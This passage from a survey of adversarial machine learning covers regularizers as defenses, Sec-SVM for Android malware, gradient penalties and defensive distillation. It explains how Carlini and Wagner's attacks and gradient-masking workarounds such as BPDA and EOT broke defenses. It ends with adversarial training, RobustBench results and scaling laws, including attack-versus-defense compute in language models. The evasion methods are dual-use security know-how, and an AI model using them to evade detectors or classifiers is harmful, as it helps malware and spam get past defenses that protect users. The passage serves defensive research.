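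Similar results for regression are older. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) recounts that the standard ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on regression weights also correspond to worst-case disturbances of the data. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel SVMs, such as the RBF detectors for PDF malware. There the budget limits changes in the kernel's feature space. The equality may not hold for some kernels, including the RBF kernel, because the training data is always separable in that space.

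### Choosing a regularizer means choosing an attacker

Two linear classifiers with no constant term, one with weights (3, 0, 0) and the other with weights (1, 1, 1), both give the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 3. The table shows how far an attack of size ε can lower each score.

| Attack | Weights (3, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3ε | 3ε | ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | 3ε | 1.73ε | ℓ2 |
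| ℓ1 | 3ε | ε | ℓ∞ |

The two classifiers are equally robust against an ℓ∞ attacker. An ℓ1 attacker needs a total change of 1 to bring the first classifier's score to zero and a total change of 3 for the second. Spreading the weights evenly helps against the ℓ1 attacker because its changes to all features count toward one total, and no single feature has enough weight to decide the outcome.

Spreading weight evenly can also make a classifier easier to evade. If the input is (1, 0.5, 0.5), the weights (3, 0, 0) still give a score of 3, but equal weights must be 1.5 each to match it. An ℓ∞ attack now lowers the score by 3ε with the weights (3, 0, 0) and by 4.5ε with equal weights. Equal weights are still better against an ℓ1 attack, which lowers the score by only 1.5ε, compared with 3ε for (3, 0, 0).

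Papers give opposite advice about sparse weights, meaning weights that are mostly zero, because they assume different attackers. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that optimizing a linear classifier against ℓ∞ attacks produces sparse weights. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) also defends against ℓ∞ attacks, but by making the input sparse before it reaches the classifier. Both papers concern images. Spammers and malware authors usually want to change as few features as possible, and sparse weights make a classifier easier for them to evade.

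*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compared linear SVMs that differed only in their penalties. The experiments used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples from each of several datasets, half for training and half for testing. The spam filter recorded whether each of 200 words was present, and the PDF detector counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. On both tasks, the SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

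Even weights require the filter to compute nearly every feature, which is a burden on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise penalty:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

Raising ρ makes the weights more even and less sparse. In their tests, the compromise gave much sparser weights than the ℓ∞ penalty, with a modest loss of security.

They also measured evenness directly, as ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞) for d features. It equals 1 for the weights (1, 1, 1) and 1/3 for (3, 0, 0). This measure ranked classifiers' security wrongly on the PDF data, where the compromise SVM had less even weights than the standard one but was more secure. This happened because the measure counts both positive and negative weights, while an attacker who can only add keywords can use only the negative ones.

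### Bounded weights in an Android malware detector

The Android study *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applied the same idea to DREBIN, a linear SVM light enough to run on a phone. DREBIN examines an app without running it, and each feature records whether the app's manifest or compiled code contains a particular item, such as a permission, a call to a sensitive system function or a network address. The data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and yielded more than a million features. The researchers kept the 10,000 that best distinguished the classes and averaged results over ten random splits, each with 30,000 apps for training.

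Their hardened version, Sec-SVM, keeps the ordinary SVM objective but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound, which has much the same effect as adding an ℓ∞ penalty. Separate bounds for positive and negative weights let the designer treat adding a feature differently from removing one. The researchers chose the bounds by testing several pairs for detection rate and resistance to simulated attacks.

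The attacker in the main test knew every weight. The attack went through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and changed each one that would lower the score, up to a fixed number. It could add any feature but could not remove anything from the manifest, since the app needs those entries to work. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless apps, the results were:

| | Ordinary SVM | Sec-SVM |
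|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute weight, on average | about 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Changed features that cut detection to 60% | 2 | 15 |

The study describes this as roughly a tenfold improvement, although 15 is only seven and a half times 2. The difference in the largest weights explains most of the improvement, because one change can lower the ordinary detector's score by up to 2.5 but Sec-SVM's by at most 0.5. A third detector averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features. Its largest weight was about 1, which supports the suggestion that averaging linear classifiers helps by spreading the weight across features. This detector was still less secure than Sec-SVM.

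Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM. The gap may be larger on other data. When Pierazzi and colleagues trained both detectors on newer apps, the ordinary SVM caught 5,330 of 5,952 unaltered malicious apps (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%), though their false-alarm rates may have differed.

Bounded weights force an attacker to make more changes, but they cannot stop every attack. In the Android study, malicious apps had almost the same features as harmless ones after enough changes. The researchers attribute this to the choice of features, not to the learning algorithm.

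### Penalizing a neural network's gradient

In a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the part of w for very small changes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use it to repeat the linear argument:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖*, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

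A designer can therefore add the gradient's dual norm to the training loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the squared ℓ2 norm in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They traced the idea to "double backpropagation", which Drucker and Le Cun proposed in the early 1990s to make networks less sensitive to their inputs. The method has that name because training has to differentiate a quantity that is itself a derivative.

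The penalty counteracts a tendency for gradients to grow with image size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy expected an attack's effect to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, and proved that before training the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels per side gives 64 times as many inputs and so about eight times the gradient norm. In their experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, this growth persisted after training but disappeared under strong regularization.

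For a linear classifier, the formula for the worst change is exact at any budget. For a network, it shares FGSM's weakness of relying on the gradient at a single point. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 0.1 for the first 0.05 of a change and at a rate of 10 after that. For a change of 0.2, the gradient at the starting point gives an estimated rise of 0.02, but the actual rise is 0.005 + 1.5, or about 1.5.

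Such kinks are common because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The network's scores are then linear only within a region where the same units stay active. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) notes that its local expansion around an input describes only one such region, while an iterative attack like PGD can cross into others.

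The penalty also applies only at the training examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened during training. Designers cannot treat a small gradient as proof of robustness, because it may just be useless to the attacker, as when the owner of the toy filter multiplied its weights by 100.

ELLE, a 2024 method described in *SORA* (2026), penalizes departures from linearity in the loss. It picks two random points within the attacker's perturbation budget and a third on the line between them. The penalty is the difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the first two. This helps the gradient predict the loss more accurately over the whole budget, but random points can miss the direction in which the loss curves most.

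Despite these weaknesses, gradient penalties can work well in practice. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a network on ImageNet with an ℓ1 gradient penalty, using only unaltered images. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to compare it with the same kind of network trained on PGD examples.

| ℓ∞ budget | Gradient penalty | Training on PGD examples |
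|---|---|---|
| none | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

Each training step with the penalty took about 63% as long. The penalty's disadvantage grew with the budget, as one would expect if the linear approximation gets worse with distance. AutoAttack includes attacks that do not need the model's gradients, so useless gradients probably do not explain the result.

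How well the penalty worked depended heavily on the type of unit. A smaller network with ReLU units, trained with the same penalty, reached only 17% accuracy on unaltered images and 7% under attack. Replacing the ReLUs with a smooth alternative raised these figures to 60% and 30%, close to the 59% and 33% from training on PGD examples. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that a ReLU's slope jumps from zero to one, which makes the gradient penalty non-smooth and hard for ordinary training to reduce.

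### When the attacker does not fit the norm

These penalties are what Biggio and Roli call security by design, because they allow for an attacker who knows the whole model. The derivation does assume that the attacker's changes stay small in one particular norm.

Demontis and colleagues demonstrated the effect of changing the norm by altering an image of a 9 so that linear SVMs would classify it as an 8. The SVM with the ℓ∞ penalty held up better than the standard one when the changes were concentrated in a few pixels, but worse when an ℓ2 attack spread them over the image. The result agrees with the theory, though a single digit is weak evidence.

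The choice of norm mattered much less for the neural networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. Penalizing the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm of the gradient gave almost the same balance of accuracy and robustness. Reducing one norm also reduced the other, probably because the gradient was spread over many pixels. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, so the finding may not extend to larger changes or to an attacker who completely changes a few pixels.

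Some penalties protect against input changes only in certain directions. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the loss gradient to point along the input, so changes at right angles to the input have no first-order effect on the loss. This argument does not cover changes along the input, such as scaling every pixel value up or down.

A designer who knows what the attacker's edits cost can build a norm from those costs. If changing feature i costs cᵢ per unit, the total cost is Σᵢ cᵢ|δᵢ|, and its dual norm is the largest value of |wᵢ|/cᵢ. Lowd and Meek's spammer looks for this ratio of weight to cost, and penalizing the dual norm lets the filter put more weight on words with higher change costs. The Android study similarly suggests looser bounds for features that are harder to manipulate, but warns that designers may find it difficult to identify them.

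There may be no suitable norm for attackers who edit real programs. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, by transplanting code. Their attack had to change more features than it did against the ordinary SVM, which was the purpose of bounding the weights, but the finished apps differed little in size and other general statistics. They conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by a norm on the features overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

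## Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation is the best-known defense that shrank a network's gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) and presented it at a security conference in 2016.

### Training a network on another network's probabilities

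A neural network that sorts inputs into classes usually computes one raw score per class, a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 20.

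Distillation began as a way to compress networks, by training a small one to reproduce a large one's probabilities. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities, which become the "soft labels".
3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images with the soft labels, at the same temperature.
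4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it as the classifier.

The soft label for a badly written 7 might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to stop the student from fitting the training images too tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. They supposed that this lower sensitivity would stay in the weights after the temperature returned to 1, though they said this needed further formal analysis.

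Their tests used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They ran it on 100 test images, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 features.

| Attack success rate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation at temperature 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation at temperature 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

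Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points, and it almost eliminated the gradients. At temperature 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 before distillation. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) reported that the defense also stopped FGSM, but Carlini and Wagner broke the defense the same month.

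### Why the attacks stalled

The argument about temperature assumes that the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. A student trained at temperature 100 must make its logits about 100 times larger to produce confident probabilities. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Running the distilled network at temperature 1 does not scale these logits back down.

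Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit is 120 higher than the other's. At a training temperature of 20, the wrong class has probability

1 / (1 + e^(120/20)) = 1 / (1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.0025

At temperature 1 its probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Networks commonly compute in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probability as exactly zero.

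This also makes the attacker's gradient zero. For the usual loss, −log p for the correct class, the derivative with respect to each logit is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the probabilities are exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other, both derivatives are zero. Backpropagation multiplies them by the derivatives of the earlier layers, so the gradient at every pixel is also zero. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and PGD stays at its starting point.

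Changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary. Dividing all the logits by 20 does not change which is largest, so the student gives every image the same label at temperature 1 as at temperature 20. Multiplying the toy spam filter's weights by 100 also left its decision boundary unchanged.

Ordinary training can produce zero gradients by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard networks to tell filled-in ballot bubbles from empty ones. One network's predictions were so confident that its gradient was exactly zero on the first PGD step for all 1,000 images tested. The network had no defense, but a tester relying on PGD could have called it robust. Mahmood and colleagues made the attack work by computing the loss from the logits.

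### How Carlini and Wagner removed the protection

Carlini and Wagner first adapted the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. They divided the logits by the training temperature before applying softmax, which restored the gradient, and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, the attack made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Dividing the logits did not make FGSM effective again, however, and they could not explain why.

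Their second attack avoids softmax altogether. In Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker chooses a target class t and minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x') = max( max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ, −κ )

Z(x')ᵢ is the logit for class i, and c balances the size of the change against its effect. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the target class's logit, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. In the example above, f starts at 120. The gradient of f is the difference between two logits' gradients, so large logits do not make it vanish.

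This attack, with versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average change it needed when the target class was chosen at random, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

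Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the size of the change needed to fool the classifier. But the resulting ℓ2 change of 0.60 is still smaller than turning one pixel value from fully off to fully on.

The effect of temperature is better evidence against the defense. As the temperature rose from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the original attack's success rate fell from 91% to under 1%. With the new attack, temperature had essentially no correlation (−0.05) with the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification, so raising it hindered the old attack without moving adversarial examples any further from the original inputs.

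An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by crafting examples on a surrogate network. The attack runs until the target class leads by κ, so a higher κ produces a more confident error on the surrogate and makes transfer more likely. Nearly every example transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, and reaching that rate against a distilled network took κ = 40. Papernot and colleagues had pointed out in their original paper that attackers could train their own networks and rely on transfer, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that a surrogate does evade distillation. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that evaded distillation using only the network's labels.

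*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up by the technique's designers, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version and attributes this to gradient masking.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking assumes that the attacker will use the defended model's gradients, computed in the standard way, though designers seldom state this assumption. A white-box attacker can change the loss, replace part of the model when computing gradients, or craft adversarial examples on another model and transfer them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer can defeat any defense that hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors.

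In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested how common the problem was by examining nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that results from a defense's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held.

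The first kind, a shattered gradient, is missing or wrong because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative or causes numerical errors. Distillation's zeros fit here, since they come from rounding. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model normally to get its output, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

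∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

For the toy filter that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1, the spammer scores the rounded message but computes the gradient as if there were no rounding. The gradient is then the usual weights, (2, −1, 0.5). On some defenses, the attack is much less effective if the attacker also uses the approximation to compute the output.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing gradients, which reduced accuracy to zero. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had appeared to keep 80% accuracy, but the new attack lowered it to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone.

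The second kind, a stochastic gradient, comes from random choices made when the model runs. A gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages over many draws:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where t is the random transformation and E the average over its possible values. Suppose the spam filter ignores one feature at random each time and multiplies the other two by 1.5 to compensate. A single draw might give the gradient (0, −1.5, 0.75), which wrongly suggests that "free" does not matter. The average over all three possibilities is (2, −1, 0.5), so the randomness has hidden nothing from a patient spammer.

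Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some units in a neural network and scales up the rest. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it against an attack on a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the full range and brought accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

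The third kind is a vanishing or exploding gradient, which often occurs when a defense runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the image closest to the input that a generator network can produce, and classifies that image instead. An attacker can get around this by reparameterization, which means writing the input as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the defense's transformation g does not change h's outputs, g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searching over z. For Defense-GAN, the attacker looks for an adversarial example among the images the generator can produce.

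Such examples exist, but the actual defense does not find the closest image perfectly, and its errors made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA to break PixelDefend, the other defense of this kind. Reparameterization therefore shows that the idea behind Defense-GAN is unsound, but it has had less practical success than the other two remedies.

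| Defense | Hidden gradient | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
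| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

The problem continued after 2018. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that a later study by Tramèr and colleagues had the same outcome with thirteen more defenses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites recent cases in which masking or wrongly computed gradients made defenses look stronger than they were. Some defenses suspected of masking do survive attacks designed to get around it. Among the image-compression defenses in *Keep It Real*, those that produced the most realistic images lost only a little accuracy under such attacks, though another defense collapsed.

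### Checking a 2026 defense for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and warn that the signs may not catch every case:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the change still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

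In each case, an attack with more information, more steps or more freedom does no better than a weaker one, so the stronger attack must be working badly.

These signs apply to a claim by Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. The researchers trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the network when it guessed a label correctly. Half the time during training, they replaced the network's guess with a random label. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary supervised training.

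A budget of 7.0 is very large. Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of only 0.33 to make their undefended CIFAR-10 network predict a particular wrong class. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a larger undefended network, ResNet-18, also kept 46% accuracy at 7.0. They attribute this to its architecture, but a weak attack is a more likely explanation.

Two of the five signs are clear in the results for the network trained by reinforcement learning:

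| Sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Single-step beats multi-step | no single-step attack among those listed |
| Black-box beats white-box | yes: examples from a supervised surrogate leave 8% accuracy, direct PGD 56% |
| Unlimited attack fails | not tested without a limit |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | no plain random sampling, but Square Attack, a random search without gradients, gives the network almost no advantage over the supervised one |
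| Larger budget barely helps | yes: accuracy falls only from 71% to 56% as the ℓ2 budget grows from 0.5 to 7.0 |

The paper's own figures also contradict the 56% directly. In another test, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and PGD left the network with 4% accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest possible ℓ2 change in that test is

√3072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.48

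Every change allowed in the ℓ∞ test therefore also fits within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, where the ℓ2 attack left 66% accuracy. Assuming both tests used the same trained network, its robust accuracy is at most 4% at ℓ2 budgets of both 3.5 and 7.0.

Zou and colleagues took measurements to find out why their ℓ2 attack worked poorly. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, the gradient tended to change direction from one step to the next, so the steps partly canceled. Their PGD moved the image by a fixed distance of 0.3 at each step, which may have been too far. AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size, and the two networks performed nearly equally against it, at 17% and 15%.

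Zou and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. They still see a practical benefit in forcing attackers to go beyond standard PGD. The benefit looks small, since the supervised surrogate takes about 20 minutes to train on one graphics processor, compared with about 300 minutes for the defended network.

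The stronger claim is for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training. Networks trained this way kept 36% accuracy under AutoAttack's PGD, compared with 25% for supervised adversarial training. On adversarial examples made with a supervised surrogate model, they kept 31% accuracy, compared with 10%. Gradient masking cannot explain this second result, since the attack did not use these networks' own gradients. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised ones for 100.

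The combined version also shows a sign of gradient masking. Direct ℓ2 PGD left it with 49% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from a supervised, adversarially trained network left it with 23%. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they tried no attack designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they offer no robustness certificate. One such attack would start PGD from an adversarial example that already fools the supervised network and use smaller steps.

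## Adversarial training and certified robustness

In adversarial training, the designer simulates attacks while the network is learning and trains it to label the altered inputs correctly. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from 2018 and found that the claims held for only two, both of which used adversarial training. Certified defenses go further by providing a proof of robustness.

### From one exchange of moves to a training loop

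Dalvi and colleagues built an early version in 2004 for a naive Bayes spam filter, which compares how probable a message would be as spam and as legitimate mail. They worked out the spammer's easiest disguise for each message. Their new filter then calculated an incoming message's probability as spam by adding up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into it. Suppose a text full of business words has a probability of 0.001 as ordinary spam, but a spammer would disguise ten common kinds of spam, each with a probability of 0.01, as exactly that text. The new filter puts the text's probability as spam at about 0.1, a hundred times higher.

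The calculation covered one move by each side. A spammer who went on to study the new filter could look for another disguise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy let the attack keep pace with the model. At every training step, they made fresh FGSM examples from the current network and minimized the average of two losses:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

On MNIST digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

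Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal that such methods approximate:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, for example those that alter no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the designer solves the outer minimization. Training on FGSM examples is the special case in which the attack takes a single step.

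In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current network, starting from a random permitted point.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

For a linear classifier, the second step needs no search. With a budget of 0.1, the worst version of the toy filter's spam message is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), which scores 0.65 instead of 1.0. The filter trains on this version, labeled as spam. Training this way has the same effect as the per-example penalty on the weights' dual norm.

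### Why the simulated attack has to be strong

If the loss is small for every permitted change, no permitted attack can fool the network on that input. Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee. However, training never sees the true maximum, only the loss at the point x̂ that the simulated attack found, and

L(θ, x̂, y) ≤ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Adversarial training can push the loss on the attack's examples almost to zero while the highest loss within the allowed perturbations stays large. The network only has to classify correctly the points that the attack reaches, and it can do that by changing its gradient so that the attack reaches harmless points.

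Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 90% of unaltered images, 95% of images altered by FGSM and none altered by PGD. Accuracy can be higher under FGSM than on unaltered images because the attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and a network can learn to infer the label from that change.

Single-step training can succeed. *Fast is better than free* (2020) starts FGSM from a random point inside the budget, and its network keeps 43.21% accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, close to the 44.04% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. The designer still has to test with a stronger attack than the one used in training, because the training loss alone does not show whether single-step training has succeeded.

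### Robust accuracy on the public leaderboard

Adversarial training adds no components to the finished network. An attacker with the weights therefore has the whole defense and can compute usable gradients, so a tester can run the strongest known attacks directly. RobustBench requires entries to be testable in this way, accepting only models that generally have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimization when classifying. Its maintainers argue that other defenses often only obstruct gradient-based attacks, though they make an exception for defenses with robustness proofs.

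RobustBench scores entries with AutoAttack and also accepts attacks designed for particular models, which sometimes lower the score. One entry based on a neural differential equation had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network it was built on reduced its accuracy to 64.20%.

As of April 2026, the top entry on CIFAR-10 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained with ten PGD steps per image. The ImageNet figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation last changed in March 2025.

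| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
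| ImageNet, 4/255 | best entry, a larger Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.04%, narrowly refuting a claim that it would stay at or above 45%. But this was less than two points below the 45.8% that they had measured with twenty-step PGD, whereas better attacks on defenses that mask gradients often reduced accuracy to zero.

The ImageNet list omits a higher result from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports 71.0% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. The model has a billion parameters and was trained on a billion images.

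### What more data and computing power can buy

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. When those images are good, the fit implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times more computation should be used to train a network about ten times larger on about ten times as many images.

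According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computing budget, scored about one point higher.

The same fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the record network. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could be far off, but even a much lower figure would rule out reaching human performance by scaling this method alone.

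To find out why accuracy might level off, three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 altered test images that the record network got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and some of these showed a recognizable object of another class. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. If people would get all the remaining test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very near the predicted ceiling. Although the three human labelers were few and had a stake in the result, the finding undermines the assumption that changes of up to 8/255 do not alter an image's true class.

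The ambiguous images account for only part of the gap. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a given class with over 90% confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images spanned about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. They explain adversarial examples by arguing that a set filling so much of the space passes close to almost any image.

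Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even in the most robust networks, the sets' dimensions were far from those of real photographs. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Salvatore and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set fills the space. A distance of √50, or about 7.1, is still about four times the largest ℓ2 change possible when each input value can change by at most 8/255 (√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74).

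*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports that additional computation helped attackers more than it helped defenders using adversarial training in every language model studied, though larger models might eventually favor the defender. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed public data on text classifiers from the Pythia family and found that the computation needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, which is a smaller share of its total training computation. This result assumes a fixed target, and an attacker who keeps using more computation can increase the amount of adversarial training needed to meet it.

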